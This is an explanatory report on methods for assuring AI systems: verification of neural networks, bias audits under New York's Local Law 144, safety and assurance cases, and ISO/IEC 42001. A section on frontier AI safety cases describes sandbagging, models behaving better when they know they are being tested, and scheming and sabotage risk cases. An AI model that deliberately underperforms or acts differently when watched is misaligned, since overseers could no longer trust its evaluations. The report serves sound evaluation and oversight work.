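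The proof does not cover other properties. When both units are on, each extra year of experience lowers the score by one point, so an applicant with no qualifications scores 52 with 10 years' experience and 42 with 20 years'. The vendor could truthfully describe the tool as mathematically verified even though it penalises older applicants.

The proof also depends on assumptions about what happens outside the network. If the software records a missing answer as −9 qualifications, the input is outside the range the proof covers and the guarantee no longer applies. The vendor must also install exactly the network it verified. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this difference to find inputs that broke supposedly proven properties.

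The main obstacle is that the number of cases doubles with each added unit, so a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ cases, too many to check one by one. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) checked networks of this size for an aircraft collision-avoidance system by ruling out large groups of cases at once. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every network.

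Newer tools such as α,β-CROWN first calculate upper and lower limits on a network's output, and split the problem into cases only where those limits are too loose to prove the property being checked. They can handle some image-recognition networks with millions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The property is usually narrow, for example that tiny changes to one photograph won't change the label the network gives it. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) gives guidance on using formal methods to assess this kind of robustness.

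Leading LLMs are far too large for these tools, but the vendor could still verify part of its product. An LLM could extract the applicant's experience and qualifications from each CV, and a small network could then calculate the score. The vendor could prove that extra qualifications never lower the score, but it would still need thousands of tests to find out how often the LLM overlooks a GCSE.

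## Bias audits

A bias audit looks for differences in a tool's results between groups. For example, a hiring tool that hardly ever overlooks a candidate's GCSE can still shortlist men more often than women.

### From paired CVs to tests of software

Bias auditing grew out of research on human prejudice, such as the paired-CV experiments CDEI cites, which used white British and South Asian names. The two CVs in each pair are equally good, so if CVs with one group's names keep getting better replies, the name is the likely reason.

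Hiring software is easier to test with paired CVs than an employer is. A tester can submit thousands of pairs, and the two CVs in each pair can be identical apart from the name. A human recruiter would notice that the CVs matched.

Suppose the council's auditor submits 500 such pairs and the tool treats both CVs alike in 470 of them. In 22 pairs it shortlists only the CV with the white British name, and in 8 only the CV with the South Asian name. If the tool favoured neither group, those 30 pairs would tend to split evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would happen by chance only about 1.6% of the time. So the tool probably favours white British names, though the name changed the result in only 6% of pairs.

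A paired test that changes only applicants' names can miss other causes of unequal treatment. A tool that ignores names could still mark down one group because of addresses, schools or career breaks, so auditors also compare results for real applicants. American lawyers call this kind of unequal effect "disparate impact", and New York City requires employers to measure it.

### What New York City requires

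In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*. Its Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools for hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. As DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains, an employer that uses such a tool must:

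- have had a bias audit of the tool within the past year
- publish a summary of the results
- notify candidates 10 business days before using the tool.

The auditor must be an independent expert with no financial stake in the employer or the result. But the employer hires the auditor, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

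The audit must cover sex, ethnicity and combinations of the two, but it does not have to cover age or disability. It can leave out results for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. One employer could therefore need an audit when another using the same software does not, and each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use.

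### Selection rate, scoring rate and impact ratio

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, set out the three statistics that the law relies on:

- The selection rate is the share of a group that the tool moves forward.
- The scoring rate, for tools that score people, is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample.
- The impact ratio is a group's selection or scoring rate divided by the rate of the group that does best.

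Suppose the council's tool shortlists 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women. The selection rates are 0.20 and 0.15, so the impact ratio for women is 0.15 ÷ 0.20 = 0.75.

US federal agencies use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so its audits still belong to risk assurance. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although this would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue under other discrimination laws.

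The council's 0.75 is also less certain than it looks. The usual way to calculate a 95% interval for a ratio is to work with its logarithm, whose standard error here is

√(1/150 − 1/1,000 + 1/200 − 1/1,000) ≈ 0.098.

Dividing and multiplying 0.75 by e^(1.96 × 0.098), or about 1.21, gives an interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.91. The council therefore can't tell from these data whether the tool's underlying ratio is below 0.8. With ten times as many men and women and the same selection rates, the interval would shrink to about 0.71 to 0.797, and the council could be fairly confident that the ratio was below 0.8.

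The scoring rate has a different weakness, because few employers interview everyone who scores above the median. If 510 of the men and 490 of the women score above it, the impact ratio is 0.96, which looks excellent. But if the council shortlists only the highest scorers, the 200 men and 150 women from before, the impact ratio for shortlisting is still 0.75.

### Why so few employers posted an audit

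In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The 391 employers were a random sample from a list made up largely of firms that had hired Cornell graduates, so they may not be typical of the city. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed employers to ask what the search had missed.

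| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With New York City jobs open | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With none open | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The study can't show that 95% of employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used a covered tool, and others may have decided that their recruiters gave the software too little weight for the law to apply. A few may have sent notices by email or posted an audit where the students couldn't find it. But the students would also have found nothing from an employer that had never heard of the law, or that had an audit done and kept it private.

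Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't, because they can't tell which employers have to. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided them for New York jobs.

Some evidence suggests that employers hide bad results. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to post the results. This could be rational, since the maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year and a discrimination case can cost much more. In the reports that Wright and colleagues found, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Either the tools were good or employers with poor results didn't post them, and the auditors' accounts make the second explanation more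 likely.

### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found 116 audits in 44 reports, published up to November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This figure isn't directly comparable with 9 in 386, because a single audit contains many ratios and one low ratio is enough to put it in the 53%. Some of the groups are also small, so a ratio can fall below 0.8 by chance. All of the low ratios involved ethnicity, and none came from comparing men with women alone.

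Missing data may matter more than the ratios. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the sex or ethnicity of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Suppose another 300 people applied to the council without stating their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 150 ÷ 1,300 and the impact ratio would drop from 0.75 to 0.58. If the tool shortlisted all 300 women instead, the ratio would rise to 1.73.

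Gerchick and colleagues did the same calculation for audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%, which is probably more useful.

The choice of data can also make an audit meaningless. Auditors may use test data when there isn't enough from real applicants, and some have used scores from a random number generator, which contain no information about the tool. Auditors may also pool data from several employers. The vendor could give the council a pooled audit with a ratio of 0.9 that included few or none of the council's applicants. The council's stricter cut-off might still produce a ratio of 0.75.

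### Enforcement and what changed in 2026

DCWP has mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's first two years of enforcement and called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers obey the law.

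The Comptroller's staff also repeated a DCWP check on 32 companies. DCWP had found one problem, while the staff found at least 17 potential ones, including doubts about the auditors' independence and the data. All 32 companies had published an audit, so this comparison doesn't cover employers that published none.

DCWP answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another, but declined to research why complaints are so rare or to create a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. Those recommendations were probably the most likely to uncover missing audits. Timko and Schmidt still expect firmer enforcement, though their firm sells these audits and would benefit from it.

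The agency has since become more ambitious. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a bigger budget, more staff and a research and analytics division. Algorithmic decisions are among Levine's priorities, and The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. These changes should help the agency enforce Local Law 144, but it will also need investigators for its other priorities, including hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions.

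Other states have been slow to adopt the audit requirement. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that since January 2026 Illinois has banned AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, and requires employers to tell employees when they use AI for these decisions. Connecticut's rules, which start in October 2027, draw on New York's law but require disclosure instead of audits. Connecticut courts may consider anti-bias testing as evidence in a discrimination case, which gives employers a reason to test voluntarily.

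Local Law 144 relies on other discrimination laws to attach consequences to a bad ratio. One of these is the federal protection against disparate impact, which the Trump administration is attacking, according to *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026). Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that protection.

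### Why fairness measures conflict

Even a precisely measured impact ratio of 0.75 doesn't prove that a tool is unfair. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 men and 150 of the 1,000 women could do the job well, and the tool shortlists exactly those people. It has made no mistakes, yet the ratio is 0.75. If equal numbers of men and women could do the job, the same ratio would mean that the tool had treated women worse.

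Real tools make mistakes, and then more measures come into conflict. Imagine a version that shortlists 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones, whatever their sex:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 200 | 150 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 160 | 120 |
| Unqualified and shortlisted | 80 | 85 |
| Selection rate | 24% | 20.5% |
| Share of those shortlisted who are qualified | 67% | 59% |

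A qualified woman has the same chance of being selected as a qualified man, so by that measure the tool is fair. The selection rates for women and men differ, but the impact ratio of 0.85 satisfies the four-fifths rule. The women on the shortlist are also less often qualified than the men, and a recruiter who sees this could become more prejudiced against women.

If a hiring tool shortlists 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified applicants in each group, the share of a group's shortlisted applicants who are qualified is 0.8*p* ÷ (0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of the group that is qualified. This result rises with *p*, so if *p* differs between men and women, one group's shortlist will contain a larger share of qualified applicants. The vendor can't tune the tool to remove this difference while keeping error rates equal, unless the tool never shortlists an unqualified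 applicant. Making the shortlists equally reliable would otherwise require different chances of being shortlisted for qualified men and women, or for unqualified men and women.

CDEI saw value in having several standard measures of bias, from which people could pick the most relevant. The council should make that choice before it sees the results, as it should when setting the pass mark for a test.

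It also needs evidence of who is qualified, which is hard to get because the council's own records reflect the judgement of past recruiters, who may have been biased. An impact ratio avoids this difficulty by ignoring qualifications, but that means it can't answer the question that, according to Burrows, any screening device raises under civil rights law: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" A low ratio is best treated as a reason to investigate that question.

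### Measures used in the wrong place

Official guidance doesn't always help with the choice. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report for the research group World Privacy Forum, examines "AI governance tools" from governments and multilateral organisations. These range from questionnaires to software for measuring or removing bias. The report combines a survey of the tools with a literature review and detailed case studies of fairness and explainability.

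VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds* reports that 38% of the 18 AI governance tools reviewed included "faulty fixes". These methods could do harm by giving false confidence, because they lacked the usual quality checks for software or relied on measures unsuited to uses beyond their original one. The four-fifths rule, a convention from American hiring, could cause this kind of problem. A health service that applied it to a cancer test could mistake a real difference in disease rates for bias.

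The 38% amounts to about seven tools, and it measures how often doubtful methods appear, not how many people they have harmed. VentureBeat also notes that companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Google developed or distributed some of these methods while building many of the AI systems the methods are used to measure.

### Sensitive data and the 2026 EU amendment

An auditor who wants to compare ethnic groups has to know applicants' ethnicity. European data protection law puts ethnicity, health and religion in "special categories" that organisations can use only on limited grounds. The ICO's auditors found that guessing ethnicity from names is no substitute for collecting it. An employer may therefore have to choose between collecting sensitive data and not knowing whether its tool discriminates.

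The EU's AI Act eased restrictions on sensitive personal data by letting providers of high-risk systems, which include most recruitment tools, use it to detect and correct bias. The Act did not give the same permission to employers using these tools, even though an employer's own settings can introduce bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the permission in July 2026 to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models.

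To meet the conditions, an organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. It must limit reuse, protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation, control who has access and record why it needed the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. For the newly included organisations, the use must also be strictly necessary to deal with bias likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

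The extension doesn't require anyone to look for bias, so an employer can still choose not to check. It also doesn't apply to a British council's own hiring, though it could help the vendor's customers in the EU.

Organisations must not let other parties access the sensitive data. This condition could hinder independent audits, because an outside auditor may well count as another party. The auditor might then have to write the code for the audit, let the employer run it and see only the totals for each group. That would protect applicants' privacy, but the auditor would have to trust the employer to run the code on the right data.

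## Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a given use in a given setting. A council that has an impact assessment, a test report and a bias audit for its screening tool may still need such an argument to know whether together they justify using it. When an assurance case is about safety, engineers call it a safety case.

### The parts of a case

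The top claim is the conclusion, such as that the tool is acceptable for shortlisting clerical applicants at this council. The context is the exact situation in which the tool is used, including its version, the council's settings and the jobs it covers. Nobody can test such a broad claim directly, so the author breaks it into sub-claims, such as that the tool rarely overlooks a GCSE and that recruiters review borderline scores. Each of the most specific sub-claims rests on evidence, such as the results from 3,000 CVs. Assumptions are statements the case relies on without proving, such as that next year's applicants will resemble last year's.

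The argument explains why the sub-claims, if true, would establish the top claim. It is easy to leave out. Without it, the chief executive has a folder of good reports but has to guess why that evidence is enough, and may not notice that nobody checked what happens to late applications.

Authors usually draw an assurance case as a diagram. According to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, researchers at York developed GSN because safety cases at the time were almost entirely prose, which was often unclear and badly structured. The main alternative is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) chose CAE for their *Safety case template for frontier AI* because its diagrams are simpler for newcomers.

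| Part of the case | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim and sub-claims | Goals | Claims |
| Argument | Strategies, with justifications | Arguments |
| Evidence | Solutions | Evidence |
| Context | Context | Usually part of the claim's wording |
| Assumptions | Assumptions | Often side-claims attached to an argument |

Goemans and colleagues rely on two kinds of argument. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, and fails if a part is missing. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar, and fails if the two aren't similar enough. The council uses substitution whenever it treats old CVs as a guide to new ones.

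### From nuclear power to other industries

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Railways, offshore oil and gas, and the armed forces later adopted them. The regulator sets a goal, and the operator has to argue that it has met that goal, instead of following a detailed rulebook.

That suits AI, which has few settled rules. But it also means a regulator needs staff who can tell a good argument from a bad one, which is harder than checking a list.

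### AMLAS, stage by stage

York's AMLAS method produces a safety case for a single machine-learning component, such as the pedestrian detector in a self-driving car. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, which run alongside the component's development. In each stage, the team completes a ready-made GSN argument with its own evidence.

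| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | Safety requirements for the component |
| 2. Safety requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model, and the results of checking that they are the right ones |
| 3. Data | The model's requirements | Justified data requirements; separate data for development, internal testing and verification; a log and validation results |
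| 4. Learning | The model's requirements, development data and internal test data | A model, a log of design choices and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model, its requirements and the verification data | Verification results and a log of how the team got them |
| 6. Deployment | The model, the system's safety requirements, descriptions of the system and its surroundings, and realistic scenarios | Integration test results and a log of errors to expect |

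Scoping establishes what the rest of the car needs from the component. In one of the guide's examples, the component must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. The requirement can be looser if another part of the car provides a backup.

The second stage turns this into measurable requirements. "Correct position" might become "within five pixels of the true position". The model also needs robustness requirements, such as detecting people whatever their pose. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single accuracy figure, because some errors are worse than others. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than misreading it as 30.

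Data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, but complete coverage is seldom possible. A system that recognises 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction faces 16,856 combinations, so the team has to find the gaps and explain why they don't matter. The people who collect verification data try to make the model fail, and they don't share that data with the model's developers.

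In the fourth stage, developers train several candidate models, choose one and record why. Verification then has to be sufficiently independent of development. It can use tests, formal proof or both, and must include at least one check for every requirement.

Finally, the team installs the model and tests the whole system, perhaps in simulation and then on a track. It also plans for errors. If another object briefly hides a pedestrian from the camera, the car can assume that the person is still there. If the team finds a problem at any stage, it may have to return to an earlier one. For example, if the model does badly in bright sunlight, the team may need more pictures taken in sunlight.

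*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking component and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence in the AMLAS process, which is a lot of work for one component. AMLAS is designed mainly for models that finish learning from labelled examples before anyone uses them, so it fits a pedestrian detector better than a chatbot.

### A short case for a pedestrian detector

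Imagine a driverless shuttle that carries passengers around a town centre. Its camera takes 30 pictures a second, and the shuttle brakes if its model finds a pedestrian in most of the last 15. A much simplified case, with invented figures, might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The detector misses at most 1 in 200 pedestrians at marked crossings |
| Context | This shuttle, on this route, in daylight, at up to 30 km/h |
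| Argument | Each picture is fairly reliable, a majority vote makes up for most errors, and the shuttle doesn't run in untested conditions |
| Sub-claim 1 | The model finds the pedestrian in 80% of pictures that contain one. Evidence: results on verification pictures that the developers never saw |
| Sub-claim 2 | A vote over 15 pictures misses at most 1 in 200 pedestrians. Evidence: a calculation |
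| Sub-claim 3 | The shuttle stops when the light is too low. Evidence: track tests at dusk |
| Assumption | Errors in different pictures are independent |

If the assumption holds, the model has about a 0.42% chance of finding a pedestrian in seven or fewer of the 15 pictures, which supports the top claim.

But this assumption is the weakest part of the case. Fifteen pictures take half a second, during which the shuttle travels about four metres, so they all show nearly the same scene. If the model can't distinguish a dark coat from a dark wall in the first picture, it probably can't in the fifteenth. If this happens with 1% of pedestrians, and the calculation is right for everybody else, the detector misses about 1.4% of pedestrians, and using more pictures can't bring that below 1%.

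The team could instead test whole approaches to crossings. 600 independent approaches with no misses would support the claim of 1 in 200, by the 3/*n* rule for tests without a failure. The team could also add radar, which tends to fail for different reasons.

The target is another weak point, because a shuttle that encountered 1,000 pedestrians a day could fail to detect five of them and still satisfy the top claim. AMLAS would not necessarily reveal this problem, because it takes the safety requirements for the whole system as given from a separate safety process.

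### Defence, health and vehicles

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is a directive on how the armed forces develop and use AI, and its subjects include safety and assurance. *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026), part of the ministry's wider safety rules, links safety case reports, where they apply, to the points at which officials approve equipment during its life.

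AI is hard to fit into these cases. The Military Aviation Authority warned in *MAA RN 2025/04* (2025) that AI may introduce risks that are hard to quantify in a whole-system safety case. It said it could not yet prescribe a solution without "architectural mitigation", which means designing the rest of the system to contain the AI's errors.

In England, two NHS standards require a hazard log and a clinical safety case for health software, including software that uses AI. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy their products. A separate case for deployment is useful because a hospital can introduce a fault that the manufacturer never sees, for example by connecting a good diagnostic tool to the wrong records.

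Matsuno and Yamamoto (2013) point out in *An implementation of GSN community standard* that ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, requires a safety case. The standard mainly deals with malfunctions in electronics and software, but a pedestrian detector can miss someone without malfunctioning. UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers self-driving vehicles. It requires a safety case and lists what the case must address, but doesn't set a pass mark or prescribe particular road tests. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles more generally and calls for an assurance argument. UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

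### Arguing that a frontier model lacks a capability

A frontier model has no single route or set of users, so its context is much harder to define than the shuttle's. Researchers began adapting safety cases to these models in earnest in 2024. Buhl, Sett and colleagues argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that safety cases could help both companies and governments. In *Safety cases at AISI* (2024), the UK government's AI Security Institute said it would sketch cases for models more advanced than any that existed, focusing on autonomy and loss of control.

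Goemans and colleagues, some of whom worked at the institute, distinguish three arguments that a model won't cause a given harm. An inability argument is that the model couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards. A control argument is that the safeguards would prevent it. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause the harm but consistently behaves well.

Their template makes an inability argument about cyberattacks:

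1. Identify who might misuse the model, how, and against what target. One example is a technical non-expert who looks for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
2. Choose test tasks that require similar skills, such as exercises in which the player has to find text hidden in a computer system.
3. Set a threshold. The model must not raise the non-expert's performance to that of a cybersecurity apprentice.
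4. Test the model as a determined attacker would use it, with good prompts, software tools and extra training.
5. If it stays below the threshold, conclude that it can't give this kind of attacker meaningful help.

The developer repeats this for other attackers and targets, starting with the easiest ways to do harm. If the model can't help with these, it probably can't help with harder ones. This doesn't work for entirely new kinds of attack, because nobody knows what to test. For such attacks, the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline.

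A defeater is a reason why a claim could be false despite the evidence for it. Developers under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly. Testers might fail to bring out its full ability. A hostile government could train it further on a private collection of software flaws. The model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. That possibility is harder to dismiss now that OpenAI and Apollo Research have found that models behave better when they are more aware of being tested.

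An inability argument fails most simply when the model passes the tests. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning the models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to show much. A developer in this position needs harder tests or a different argument. Arguments from control and trustworthiness are harder to establish because they depend on safeguards working under attack or on the model behaving well when nobody is checking.

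### What developers have published

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. It then used test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

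Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on this case for three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) challenged the first step with two accidents that involved no stealth. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012.

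These examples show that one bad change can get past ordinary controls, but they don't show that a saboteur would escape notice. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm.

The reviewers found the second step weak too. The tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or written it only as research.

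Anthropic publishes risk reports, which make similar arguments at greater length. Anthropic (2025) released a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, as an example of the argument it expected to need for more capable models. Its first report under a new version of its safety policy followed in February 2026. The second, published in August, was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report's most important claim about misalignment is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so this part of the report still depends heavily on an inability argument.

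None of this gives customers what they need to write their own cases. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) considers a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write its product code. The company would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, but frontier developers don't currently supply such cases.

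### The Nimrod and paper safety

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaked fuel touched a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case that missed the danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave led *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry into the wider issues behind the loss. In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he explained that the ministry had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers. The crews and engineers at the aircraft's home base had no part in writing it, and few knew that it existed. About 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, remained open or poorly controlled when officials signed off the case during a PowerPoint presentation.

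Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the review as saying that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. This is confirmation bias. Someone who sets out to argue that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is. Haddon-Cave warned that a GSN diagram can make this worse, because its top goal is already the desired answer and a complicated diagram gives false comfort.

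Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable. The review recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and giving front-line crews and engineers a major role in writing them. This advice is hard to follow. Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation* reports that offshore safety cases are now 400 to 800 pages long, and that very few of the workers they are meant to protect will read one.

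AI could make this problem worse by producing a coherent case that nobody understands. In their paper on understanding, Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers be required to show they can explain and challenge a case, and to list what they don't understand. Barrett and colleagues devised tests for this but haven't yet tried them on real decision-makers.

### Counter-arguments and outside reviewers

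Recording objections in the case itself can help counter confirmation bias. CAE authors can attach defeaters to claims. The 2021 version of GSN added a notation for "dialectic", or argument and counter-argument, according to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021). Recording objections only helps if somebody resolves them. DeepMind listed several defeaters to its own case, but its reviewers complained that it neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

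Independent reviewers have less reason to want the system to pass. DeepMind's reviewers set out to show that deployment was unsafe, and wrote three counter-cases. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report about automated research. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, whose own evidence it found inadequate. This matters because a company that reaches the right conclusion by a poor argument may get the next one wrong.

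Outside review isn't yet routine, however. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review of each risk report but had not done so for the August one, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

### False precision

Some authors would like to give a case a single confidence figure. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers could eventually assign a probability to each claim and combine them, but the result depends on how the claims are related. Suppose the top claim is true only if ten sub-claims are, and each has a 95% probability of being true. If the sub-claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they are always either all true or all false, it is 95%, and if no two can be false at once, it is 50%. An author could report any figure from 50% to 95% by changing an assumption that few readers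 would notice.

DeepMind's reviewers tried weighing the evidence numerically but published only verbal ratings such as "weak", because the probabilities were subjective and the tests overlapped. Goemans and colleagues likewise decided against a numerical limit on overall cyber risk because they thought it would suggest more rigour than current methods allow. Verbal ratings are also vague, but readers are less likely to multiply them together. Numbers remain useful for things people can count, such as how often the shuttle fails to detect a pedestrian.

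### Keeping a case up to date

Feakins and colleagues argue that work on frontier safety cases focuses too much on the moment of deployment. They draw a comparison with aircraft, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because they didn't crash in testing. A safety case should therefore begin with the design and continue until the system is retired. This is a fair criticism of the cyber template, which starts with a finished model, although the template includes a procedure for revising the case if new threats appear.

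Such a procedure is especially important for frontier models, because their developers are constantly trying to make them more capable. DeepMind's case relies partly on its model lacking situational awareness, but its reviewers pointed out that this ability makes a product more useful, so the company has a commercial reason to develop it. The reviewers wanted the case to specify what behaviour would invalidate it. The shuttle's operator could set such conditions quite easily, by committing to suspend the service if the detector misses more than an agreed number of pedestrians in a month, and by requiring a new case before the shuttle runs after dark.

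## Management system standards and certificates

An assurance case covers one system in one setting. A vendor with dozens of customers may prefer something it can show to all of them, such as a certificate for how it manages its AI work. The main standard for these certificates is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), better known as ISO/IEC 42001. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can follow it, so both the vendor and the council could seek a certificate.

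A management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes that an organisation uses to run some part of its work. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO 9001, which covers quality, and ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security. A company that already follows one of those can build on it. However, BSI, the UK's national standards body, which also sells certification, warns that the scope of an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate doesn't automatically extend to AI.

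### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. For the vendor of the CV-screening tool, they might work out like this:

| Clause | What the organisation has to do | What the vendor might produce |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Establish its role, its legal duties, whom its AI affects and which activities the system covers | A written scope |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy, provide resources and assign responsibilities | A policy from the directors and a named person who reports to them on AI |
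| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria, assess risks, choose controls and set objectives | A risk register, a treatment plan and a list of controls |
| 7. Support | Provide competent staff and keep documents in order | Training records |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans, including risk and impact assessments | Dated results of each assessment |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, audit itself and have top managers review the system | Error figures, an internal audit report and minutes |
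| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and remove their causes | A log of corrective actions |

The vendor itself decides much of what counts as acceptable. The standard requires it to have criteria for separating acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but the vendor chooses those criteria. Similarly, data are good enough if they meet the vendor's own requirements for the context. Two vendors could therefore hold the same certificate while one tolerates ten times as many wrongful rejections as the other.

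### Controls and the statement of applicability

A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a policy, a test or a second signature. Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives, according to Mohandas's guide for the group Women in CyberSecurity. The objectives cover policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the AI life cycle, data, information for interested parties, the use of AI, and suppliers and customers.

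Under ISO 42001, an organisation first decides how to treat each risk and which controls that requires. It then compares those controls with Annex A to check whether it has missed any, as the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* describes. It can leave out Annex A controls it doesn't need and add its own.

The result is the statement of applicability, which records the necessary controls and gives a reason for including or excluding each one. Part of the vendor's statement might look like this:

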